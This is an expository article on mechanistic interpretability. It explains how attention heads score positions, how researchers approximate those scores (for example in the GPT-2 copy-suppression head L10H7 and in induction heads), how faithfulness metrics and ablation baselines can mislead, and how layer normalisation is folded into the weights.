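# Approximations used to explain where an attention head looks in a real transformer

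## How an attention head decides where to look

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It carries information from earlier positions in a text to the position where the model is predicting the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, often want to know why a particular head takes its information from one earlier word rather than another. A formula gives the exact answer, and anyone who has the model's weights can evaluate it. But the formula has too many interacting parts for a person to read, so explanations of attention heads use simpler approximations. How far to trust an explanation depends on what its approximation leaves out.

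### From tokens to a score

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model family that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with an unembedding vector for each vocabulary entry. The resulting numbers, called logits, rank the candidates for the next token.

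Each layer only adds to what is already at a position, so a head reads the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have written there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its method of analysing transformers on this fact, and a lot of later work uses its notation.

Each head has four learned matrices. $W_Q$ turns the residual stream at the current position into a query. $W_K$ produces a key and $W_V$ a value from the residual stream at that position and at every earlier one. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions. The softmax function exponentiates the scores for one query and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by $W_O$, and adds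 the result to the residual stream at the current position.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act in two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads from. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. To show that the two circuits are separable, they imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. Most of what makes a head hard to explain is therefore in the QK circuit.

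Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the query position and $x_j$ for the residual stream at the key position. In its simplest form the score is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors while the other stays fixed. If $x_j$ is a sum of five parts, the score is the sum of five scores, one for each part. Nearly every explanation of a head's attention relies on this property, because it lets researchers calculate how much each part contributed to the score.

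A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. The first records how much a token resembles a name, and the second how strongly the model expects a name to come next. The text is "Mary Rose thanked", with vectors

$$x_1 = (1, 0), \qquad x_2 = (0.5, 0), \qquad x_3 = (0, 1),$$

where "Rose" gets half marks because it is also a flower. Let the head have a single dimension, with $W_Q = (0 \;\; 2)$ and $W_K = (1 \;\; 0)$. Then

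$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only nonzero entry of $W_{QK}$ connects the query's second coordinate to the key's first, so this head attends to names when a name is expected. At "thanked", $x_3^\top W_{QK} = (2, 0)$. The dot products of this vector with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax exponentiates them to 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides by their sum, 11.11. The resulting attention pattern is 0.67 on "Mary", 0.24 on "Rose" and 0.09 on "thanked".

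An attention head can give a low score to a vector similar to the one it is comparing against. In the example, the vector most similar to $x_3$ is $x_3$ itself, and it receives the lowest score of the three. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, generalizes this point. He splits the bilinear form of a head into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part and proves that, for almost all choices of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with a head dimension $n$ no more than half the width of the residual stream, the symmetric part has $n$ positive and $n$ negative eigenvalues. All 9,512 heads that he inspected in fourteen language models fit this description. Each of those heads therefore has some directions in which a vector scored against itself gets a positive number and others in which it gets a negative one. Training determines which directions matter on real text.

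### The full formula

The bilinear form leaves out several things that a real model computes. For a model built like GPT-2, the complete calculation has three lines:

$$x_i = E_{t_i} + p_i + \sum_{c} c_i$$

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\big(W_Q\, N(x_i) + b_Q\big)^{\top} \big(W_K\, N(x_j) + b_K\big)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Here $E_{t_i}$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, $p_i$ is a learned vector for that position, and the $c_i$ are the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers at that position. $N$ is layer normalisation, $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are learned bias vectors, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in a query or key. $A_{ij}$ is the attention pattern. The sum in its denominator stops at $i$ because a head cannot read from later positions.

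Two of these additions are fairly harmless. The square root is a constant, 8 for a head with 64 dimensions. The biases turn the product in the numerator into four terms, but two of these do not depend on the key position, so they shift all of a query's scores by the same amount and the softmax cancels them. That leaves the main term and the product of $b_Q$ with the key, which makes the head favour certain kinds of token whatever the query contains. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a term of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some heads favour names in general. In other heads the biases hardly matter, and researchers drop them after checking.

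The serious simplifications happen in four places.

The $N$ in the second line is normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The division causes trouble because the divisor depends on the whole vector. If an earlier layer writes something large into the residual stream, everything else in the vector shrinks in proportion, and the score is no longer a plain sum of contributions. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their main equations, as does O'Desky. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) keeps the biases and the square root in its version of the score, but still presents the result as correct only up to an approximation of the normalisation.

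The inputs are the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, numbered from 0, with twelve heads in each, so 120 heads and ten MLP layers have written to the stream before layer 10. Counting the embedding and the position vector, each input to a head in layer 10 is a sum of 132 terms, so the score is a sum of 17,424 products. Explanations usually replace these inputs with something far simpler, such as a single fixed vector for each token.

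Position enters GPT-2 through $p_i$. Without normalisation and the earlier layers, the score expands into the four products O'Desky writes out: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. A researcher who looks only at tokens keeps the first product and discards the rest. Many newer models have no $p_i$. Rotary embeddings rotate the query by angles that grow with the distance between the two positions, so the matrix between $x_i$ and $x_j$ is different at every distance and, strictly speaking, there is no single $W_{QK}$ to examine. Another scheme, ALiBi, uses the same matrix at every distance and subtracts a fixed penalty for each step of distance.

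Positions compete for attention through the denominator in the third line, so the weight on each position depends on all the scores for the same query. Adding a second "Mary" to the toy text lowers the weight on the first from 0.67 to 0.40, although its score stays at 2. Kamath and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, which breaks scores into parts but does not directly explain why a head attended to one position over the others.

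### Two heads that researchers have taken apart

Much of the evidence on how well these simplifications work comes from two kinds of head, both in small and by now old models.

The first is a copy-suppression head. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7). Given the prefix "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. At the word "and", L10H7 picks up this prediction, attends back to "love", and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". To see how common this behaviour is, they sampled examples from the 5% of predictions in a large set of web text that the head affected most. They counted an example as copy suppression if a token from the context met three conditions: it was among the model's top ten predictions at the head's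 input, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. All three conditions were met in 80% of the examples.

An induction head continues patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later A again, the head attends from the second A to B and raises the prediction of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat". Elhage and colleagues first described these heads in models with two attention layers and no MLPs, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) later looked for them in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The mechanism needs two heads. A head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and writes information about "cat" into the residual stream at "sat". When "cat" appears again, the induction head's query best matches the key at "sat", which carries this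 information. The head's OV circuit then copies "sat" into the prediction.

The embeddings of the two tokens alone don't explain where either head looks. For L10H7, the query has to contain a prediction built up by earlier layers, because the token at the query position is "and", which has no particular connection with "love". For the induction head, the key has to contain information added by earlier layers, because the embedding of "sat" doesn't record that "cat" came before it. A simplification of the inputs that works for one head may make the explanation of the other wrong.

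### Why the pattern itself is not enough

Running the model on a text and printing the attention pattern shows exactly where a head attends, but only for that text, and it doesn't explain why. Kamath and colleagues discuss a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their earlier analysis had treated the attention patterns as given, so it could show only that information flowed from "Sally" to the answer. They wanted to know why the model attended to "Sally" and not to some other word. The score by itself doesn't explain this either, because a single number hides how the two tokens interact, as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*.

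A readable formula should also predict where a head will look on inputs nobody has run. The induction rule doesn't depend on particular words, so the head should work even on gibberish. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. The text was unlike anything in training, but the heads attended where the rule predicted.

A description of a head is easier to get wrong when it is based only on a narrow set of texts. Before 2023, researchers had found heads like L10H7 using unfinished sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop, Mary hands over some milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it. The heads made the correct answer, "John", less likely. Other researchers had found heads that did the reverse of induction on repeated sequences. McDougall and colleagues argue that copy suppression explains both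 behaviours, which had seemed unrelated. In their measurements, L10H7 scored higher on each behaviour than any other head in GPT-2 Small.

Reading the weights can also reveal mistakes that no one has thought to look for. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" promote "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head must also promote "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors by reading the largest entries in the multiplied-out weights.

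A one-layer model is easier to explain because its QK circuit reduces, apart from position, to a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, that table has 2.5 billion entries for each head. In a later layer, no table of token pairs is exact, because the score also depends on the output of every earlier layer.

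## Choosing a measure of what an approximation loses

Anyone who explains a later-layer head with a table of token pairs has to report how much the table gets wrong, which depends on the stage of the calculation they compare. For L10H7, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query input with the unembedding vector of one token and the key input with the effective embedding of another, which is the output of GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer given that token alone. They scored every pair of tokens in the vocabulary this way. For 95.72% of the query tokens, the highest-scoring key was the same token, as copy suppression predicts. On real text, the key half of the same approximation did much worse. At positions with an average attention weight of 0.21, it lowered the weight by a median of 0.09.

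### Five stages at which to compare

Ranks in a weight table record only the order of the scores, while the softmax depends on the gaps between them. In the toy text "Mary Rose thanked", an approximation that halved every score would keep all the ranks but change the attention weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A table also treats all pairs of tokens alike, although the tokens in most pairs rarely occur together in a text.

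Comparing the scores themselves can instead overstate what an approximation loses. An approximation that added 10 to all three scores would have a large error but produce exactly the same attention pattern, because the softmax cancels any shift shared by all the scores. Only errors in the difference between two key positions' scores for the same query affect the pattern.

An attention pattern is closer to what the head does, but the same change in weight can affect the head's output very differently. If an approximation moves weight from one "Mary" to another, the output will hardly change if the head reads nearly the same value from both. Moving that weight to "thanked" could change the output a lot.

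The next possibility is to put the simplified head back into the model and compare the predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi$ is the original model's probability distribution over the next token and $\pi'$ is the distribution with the simplified head, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi(t) \log \frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It doesn't depend on which token actually came next, unlike loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token.

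The change in loss and the KL divergence can differ widely. Suppose the original model gives "war" a probability of 0.5, "love" 0.1 and everything else 0.4, and the simplified head changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the next word is "war", the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.17. If the correct token is instead an unlikely one whose probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, the loss rises by 0.69, but the divergence can be as small as 0.0002. McDougall and colleagues found that the second case was more common when they simplified L10H7.

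### Effect explained and loss recovered

A divergence of 0.01 means little by itself, because even a poor approximation of a head that barely affects the output can produce a divergence that small. Both standard summary measures therefore compare the simplified head with a baseline in which the head carries no information about the text.

McDougall and colleagues use mean ablation as the baseline, which replaces the head's output by its average over a dataset. They average the KL divergence over many predictions, once for the simplified head and once for the baseline, and define

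$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{simplified}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}} .$$

A perfect replacement scores 100%, one that does no better than the average output scores 0%, and a worse one scores below zero. Because the formula divides one average by another, predictions on which the head has a large effect count for much more than the rest. For L10H7, the 5% of predictions it affected most accounted for half of its benefit to the loss.

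Loss recovered uses the same idea with average losses:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simplified}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}} \times 100\% .$$

If ablating a head raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.10 and the simplified head brings it back to 3.02, the simplification recovers 80%. Although the measure is called a fraction, it exceeds 100% if the simplified model predicts better than the original, and it is negative if the simplification raises the loss more than the ablation does. In a 2022 test on a two-layer model, the standard account of induction heads recovered only 35% on this measure.

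### What each baseline assumes

Mean ablation assumes that a head's average output is a neutral substitute for the head doing nothing in particular. The average keeps whatever the head writes on every text and removes what varies between texts. But the head may never produce this average on any real text, and later layers can respond to it unpredictably.

Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen text. This vector is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong text. A resampled L10H7 might suppress a word that doesn't appear in the current text. The method assumes that a part of the model that doesn't matter can take its value from any text without harm, which makes resampling a demanding test of the claim that something is irrelevant. As a baseline, though, it mixes the harm from losing the right information with the harm from adding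 wrong information.

The choice of baseline can change the percentage of the effect explained, even if the explanation stays the same. Suppose a simplified head leaves an average divergence of 0.01. It explains 75% of the effect against a baseline with a divergence of 0.04, but 87.5% against a more destructive baseline with a divergence of 0.08.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter for a circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components that is supposed to perform a task. They took the published circuit with which GPT-2 Small completes sentences about John and Mary. Its discoverers had mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and found that 87% of the logit gap between the right and the wrong name remained. Miller and colleagues varied the test:

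- Resampling in place of mean ablation gave lower scores.
- Ablating the connections between components, and not whole components, gave much higher ones, with a median well above 100% when they kept track of token positions.
- Averaging the percentages for individual prompts, instead of taking the percentage of the averages, also raised the result substantially.

Even on the same test, results for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

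Mean and resampling ablation can also miss the importance of a value that is the same on every text. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only positional information, which doesn't vary between texts. Swapping in the connection's value from another text therefore changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary, even though setting the value to zero breaks the program. Similarly, if an explanation of a head leaves out a term that depends only on position, a resampling test that swaps values between equal positions can miss the omission.

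### The copy-suppression test, step by step

McDougall and colleagues tested their account of L10H7 with copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which is meant to delete everything the head does except copy suppression. They then measured how much of the head's effect was left.

The starting point is an exact identity. The head's output at a destination position $D$ is a weighted sum over source positions $S$,

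$$h_D = \sum_{S \le D} A_{DS}\, r_S ,$$

where $A_{DS}$ is the attention weight and the result vector $r_S$ is what the OV circuit would write if the head attended only to $S$. CSPA then works as follows.

1. Run the model normally and keep the real attention weights and result vectors.
2. At each destination, multiply the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to see what the model is predicting at that stage. This technique is called the logit lens.
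3. Keep the 5% of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the destination. Replace the result vectors of all the others with an average. This is the QK part of the ablation.
4. Project each remaining result vector onto the unembedding vector of its own source token, and keep it only if it points in the negative direction, so that it lowers that token's logit. This is the OV part.
5. Add the vectors up with the original attention weights and compare the model's predictions with the normal ones.

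At the end of "All's fair in love and", step 3 keeps the result vector from "love" and replaces those from weakly predicted words with an average. Step 4 then keeps only the part of the "love" vector that makes the model less likely to predict "love".

For the baseline, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated only L10H7's direct effect, the part of the head's output that reaches the logits without passing through later layers. They had found that most of the head's effect on the loss is direct. They tested on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data.

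| Parts of CSPA applied | Measure | Predictions | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK and OV | KL divergence | all | 76.9% |
| QK only | KL divergence | all | 95.2% |
| OV only | KL divergence | all | 81.1% |
| QK and OV | KL divergence | the 1% where mean ablation changes the output most | 88.1% |
| QK and OV | net change in loss | all | 82% |
| QK and OV | absolute change in loss | all | 45% |

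The QK part alone loses 4.8% of the effect and the OV part alone loses 18.9%. Together they lose 23.1%, close to their sum, so most of the loss comes from the OV part, which forces the head's output onto a single direction per source token. A likely reason is that L10H7 also suppresses variants of the source word, and Step 4 discards any part of the suppression that doesn't lie along the source token's own direction. In 42% of the pairs that McDougall and colleagues examined, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" when the source was "prisons".

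The two loss figures use the same predictions and differ only in how they treat signs. For the net figure, McDougall and colleagues averaged the changes in loss, so an increase on one prediction cancels a decrease on another. For the absolute figure, they averaged the absolute values of the changes. If mean ablation changes the loss on two predictions by +0.5 and −0.3, the net average is 0.1 and the absolute average is 0.4. If a simplified head leaves changes of +0.2 and −0.2, the net measure gives 100% recovered, although the loss on each prediction is still off by 0.2. The absolute measure gives 50%.

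Cancellation on this scale is realistic for L10H7, which hurts almost as many predictions as it helps. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 Small have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. The 82% therefore supports the claim that copy suppression accounts for most of the head's average usefulness, but not the claim that CSPA reproduces the head on individual predictions, for which 45% is the relevant number. On the 1% of predictions with the most extreme changes in loss, the absolute figure rises to 73.3%, so the description fits best where the head has a large effect.

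The same problem affects causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis by resampling whatever should not matter if the hypothesis is true and comparing average losses. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested averaging the absolute change in loss for each example instead, but noted that opposing causes within one example could still cancel out.

### Why 95.2% is not a score for a QK formula

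The QK part of CSPA never calculates an attention score, so the figure of 95.2% is not strong evidence that McDougall and colleagues can predict where L10H7 attends. Every $A_{DS}$ in the sum comes from the original model, with its normalisation, full residual stream and real softmax. The ablation only discards source tokens that the model doesn't strongly predict.

In a text with 1,000 distinct source tokens, the filter would keep 50. The real QK circuit still determines how the head divides its attention among those 50, and whether it attends to any of them at all. The 95.2% figure shows that nearly all of the head's direct effect comes from strongly predicted tokens. This finding is useful and rules out many other accounts of the head, but it would hold even without a formula for the scores.

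McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is weaker than a projection based on the weights, and that they don't explain precisely when, or how strongly, copy suppression switches on. When they recalculated the attention from the predicted tokens' unembedding directions and left the OV circuit unchanged, they explained 25% of the effect, or 61% after they added related words and fitted corrections for each token.

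The controls give a second reason for caution. McDougall and colleagues applied the same QK and OV ablations to every head in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 scored highest, but the ablations also preserved more than 50% of the effect for many other heads, most of which aren't copy-suppression heads. The evidence for copy suppression is therefore how far L10H7 scores above the other heads, which a reader can't judge from the 76.9% alone.

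Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They used two automated methods to extract circuits for six tasks from five models with two to four billion parameters. Ablating a task's circuit usually hurt performance more than the usual control, ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. But with one extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did on average, and with the other method by 5.4 points more. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which every task needed. Circuits built from individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. For an attention head, the equivalent control is to apply the explanation to heads it isn't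 meant to describe.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

All the CSPA figures were measured on text like GPT-2's training data. An approximation can do well on such text and fail on other text, even when the original model works well on both.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, demonstrated this with small transformers trained on balanced brackets, each with two layers and one head per layer. The models had to choose the right closing bracket, so the second head had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified that head's queries and keys by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most in a sample of training sequences. They then recalculated the attention pattern, measured how far it diverged from the original, and checked whether the model still made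 the same prediction.

With only four directions left, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's almost every time for bracket structures seen in training. On new structures, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. They also differed on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. With eight directions, the simplified model failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

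This happens because the method keeps the directions with the most variance in the sample, and these tend to hold coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or an even depth. On familiar sequences, coarse information is usually enough to pick out the right bracket. A direction with little variance can hold the finer distinction that the model needs on a harder sequence. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example from a small network trained to compute an easy feature and a hard one. The network identified the easy feature perfectly with two directions kept, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

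Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but simplifications that use no data can fail too. Friedman and colleagues also tried one of these, replacing the softmax with a rule that puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on every test except the deeper sequences, where it did slightly better, so someone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

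The effect also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and tested the models on Java and on languages absent from training. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the unfamiliar languages, especially where a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. With one head simplified, agreement on these names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. That head behaved like an induction head, which suggests that the simplification understated how widely the induction rule works. Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because code offers other clues to the right bracket.

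*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether measurements on familiar data can predict a model's behaviour on new data, with mixed results. The study trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other required correct nesting. Some models had heads whose attention on familiar strings tracked the places where nesting broke down, and those models usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. Attention patterns therefore did predict behaviour, but ablation was less reliable. Causal tests showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, and the effect of ablating a head on familiar strings correlated only weakly with the effect of ablating it on new ones. An effect-explained figure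 from ordinary web text may therefore be a poor guide to a head's role on unusual text.

An approximation can also match the original's outputs while computing them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains this worry about replacing parts of a model with simpler ones by comparing it to two sorting programs that return identical lists by different methods. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* presents evidence of such a mismatch in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, where small circuits could account for performance on a narrow task without following the model's own computation. Testing on new text can expose some of these mismatches, because two methods that agree on familiar inputs often differ on others, but it can't distinguish methods that agree on every input.

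### Which measure to report

The first step is to list which quantities the explanation is supposed to supply: the scores, the attention weights, the head's output, or all three. The next is to recalculate each of them from the explanation alone, taking everything else from the original model. The last is to choose a measure that fits the claim and report its average and spread across texts, along with the baseline and the dataset.

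| Claim | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The weights favour certain pairs of tokens | Ranks in the token-by-token table | The same table for other heads |
| A formula gives the head's scores | Error in score differences between key positions for the same query | The size of the real differences |
| A formula predicts where the head looks | Divergence between the recalculated and real attention patterns, and the change in weight on the most attended positions | The head's average pattern by position |
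| An explanation covers what the head does to the output | Effect explained, with attention recalculated if the claim includes the QK circuit | The same test on other heads, and a second baseline |
| An explanation covers why the head is useful | Loss recovered, both net and absolute | The same test on other heads |
| An explanation holds beyond familiar text | Any of the measures above, on text unlike the data used to build the approximation | The original model's own performance on that text |

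## Removing layer normalisation from the formula

The table of token pairs that McDougall and colleagues built for L10H7 contains no layer normalisation (LayerNorm), although the real head receives normalised inputs. Researchers can absorb all but one of LayerNorm's steps into the head's weights without changing any output. The exception is the division, which a table of fixed weights can only approximate.

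### What the weights can absorb

For a residual stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma(x)$ is their standard deviation, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The model learns the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$, which are the same at every position. Real models also add a tiny constant inside $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, which the formulas here ignore.

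Subtracting the mean removes the part of $x$ that points along $\mathbf{1}$. This is a linear operation with the matrix $C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. Multiplying by the gain is also linear, with a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ that has $\gamma$ on its diagonal. The query is therefore

$$W_Q N(x) + b_Q = \frac{\tilde W_Q\, x}{\sigma(x)} + \tilde b_Q, \qquad \tilde W_Q = W_Q \Gamma C, \qquad \tilde b_Q = b_Q + W_Q \beta .$$

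The key can be rewritten the same way, with $\tilde W_K = W_K \Gamma C$ and $\tilde b_K = b_K + W_K\beta$. This is called folding. If the gain for one dimension of the residual stream is 3, folding multiplies the corresponding column of $W_Q$ by 3. Anyone who reads the weights of a downloaded model without folding will therefore misjudge how much the head relies on that dimension.

Interpretability researchers rarely do this by hand. Many of them use TransformerLens, a software library that folds the weights by default when it loads a model. A set of notes on the library, *further comments*, derives each step. McDougall and colleagues worked with folded weights throughout, so the only normalisation left in their version of GPT-2 Small was the division.

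Many newer models use RMSNorm instead, which divides by the root mean square of the entries, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_h x_h^2}$. It doesn't subtract the mean and normally has no bias. The gain still folds into the weights, but the matrix $C$ must be left out because the average of the entries affects both the divisor and the result. The library's documentation, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, tells users to turn off centring and bias folding for RMSNorm.

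### Which biases affect attention

Write $\sigma_i$ for $\sigma(x_i)$ and $\tilde W_{QK}$ for $\tilde W_Q^\top \tilde W_K$. Multiplying out the folded query and key gives

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \tilde W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j} + \frac{\tilde b_Q^\top \tilde W_K\, x_j}{\sigma_j} + \frac{x_i^\top \tilde W_Q^\top \tilde b_K}{\sigma_i} + \tilde b_Q^\top \tilde b_K .$$

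After folding, the softmax still cancels both terms that contain the key bias $\tilde b_K$, so dropping this bias is exact in a model like GPT-2. With rotary embeddings, these terms do not cancel, because the model rotates the key bias by an angle that depends on the key's position.

The product of the query bias and the key varies from key to key, so dropping it is an approximation. A head designed without a query bias can still have this term. In GPT-Neo, for example, the bias of the LayerNorm before the heads supplies a query bias, and TransformerLens creates an extra parameter to hold it.

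McDougall and colleagues dropped both biases from the L10H7 table and checked the result by putting them back. The ranks of the matching tokens hardly changed, with only a tiny difference in how many came first and how many came second. This check provides little evidence about other heads, especially those that attend more to a certain kind of token regardless of the query.

### The scale at the query and at each key

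Without the biases, each score is a raw score $r_{ij}$, which is bilinear in the two residual stream vectors, divided by $\sigma_i \sigma_j$.

Without a query bias, the query's scale $\sigma_i$ divides every score for that query, so it acts as a temperature. Doubling it halves the scores, which flattens the attention pattern but leaves the order of the keys unchanged. If the head has a query bias, $\sigma_i$ doesn't divide the bias term. As $\sigma_i$ grows, the scores then depend less on the query's content and more on the bias term, which doesn't depend on that content.

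The key's scale $\sigma_j$ differs between positions. Suppose two keys both have raw scores of 5, but their scales are 1 and 1.25. Dividing by the scales gives scores of 5 and 4. If these are the only two positions, the softmax gives them attention of 0.73 and 0.27. An approximation that ignored the scales would give each of them 0.5.

Dividing by a larger scale moves a score towards zero, which reduces attention to a key with a positive score and increases attention to a key with a negative one. For example, if two keys both have raw scores of −5 and the second key's scale is 25% larger, the scores become −5 and −4, and the second key gets 0.73 of the attention. The effect also depends on the size of the raw scores. If both are 1, the same 25% difference in scale gives attention of only 0.55 and 0.45.

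Anything shared by all the keys must therefore stay in the formula until after the division. If every $x_j$ contains the same vector, that vector adds the same amount to every raw score. The softmax would cancel this shared amount, but layer normalisation first divides it by a different $\sigma_j$ for each key, so it still affects the attention pattern.

### Three ways to handle the division

Researchers usually remove layer normalisation from the formula by setting the inputs to a fixed length, freezing the scale at its real value, or linearising the normalisation around one input, and each method prevents them from answering a different question.

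For the L10H7 table, McDougall and colleagues scaled each unembedding vector and each effective embedding to length $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 27.7 for GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. LayerNorm's output always has this length before the gain and bias are applied. The matching token ranked first for 95.72% of query tokens. Scaling a query doesn't affect this result because it multiplies a whole row of the table by a positive number, which leaves the ranks unchanged, but the keys' lengths do affect the ranks.

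This treatment is exact only when the residual stream contains just the chosen vector. In a real text, the prediction of "love" shares the stream with everything else earlier layers have written. If it accounts for a fifth of the normalised vector's length, it contributes only a fifth of the score in the table. A table with fixed lengths can therefore show which tokens match, but not how strongly the head responds to a match in a given text. It also gives two occurrences of the same word the same score, even if their real scales differ.

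Freezing the scale means running the model on a text, recording $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, and treating them as constants. On that text the score is unchanged and divides exactly into contributions from each part of the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues did this when they edited the queries of later heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) froze both the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors on one prompt at a time, which made the remaining interactions between the model's features linear. It compared the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

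We can't use a frozen scale to find what the score would have been if part of the input had been missing, because removing a part also changes the scale. Suppose a key's vector has two perpendicular parts, A with length 3 and B with length 4, so its length is 5. With the query fixed, A adds 15 to the raw score and B adds 10. Dividing by the length gives a score of $25/5 = 5$, of which A contributes 3 and B contributes 2. If B is removed, the length falls to 3 and the score is still $15/3 = 5$, whereas the frozen scale would give $15/5 = 3$.

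Linearising in the strict sense uses the derivative of the normalisation, which includes the change in scale. If $u$ is the direction of the centred vector, with length 1, a small centred change $\delta$ to the input changes the normalised vector by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\big(\delta - (u^\top \delta)\,u\big).$$

The subtraction removes the part of $\delta$ that points along the vector itself, because making a vector longer or shorter doesn't change its normalised version. The table compares both approximations on the example above.

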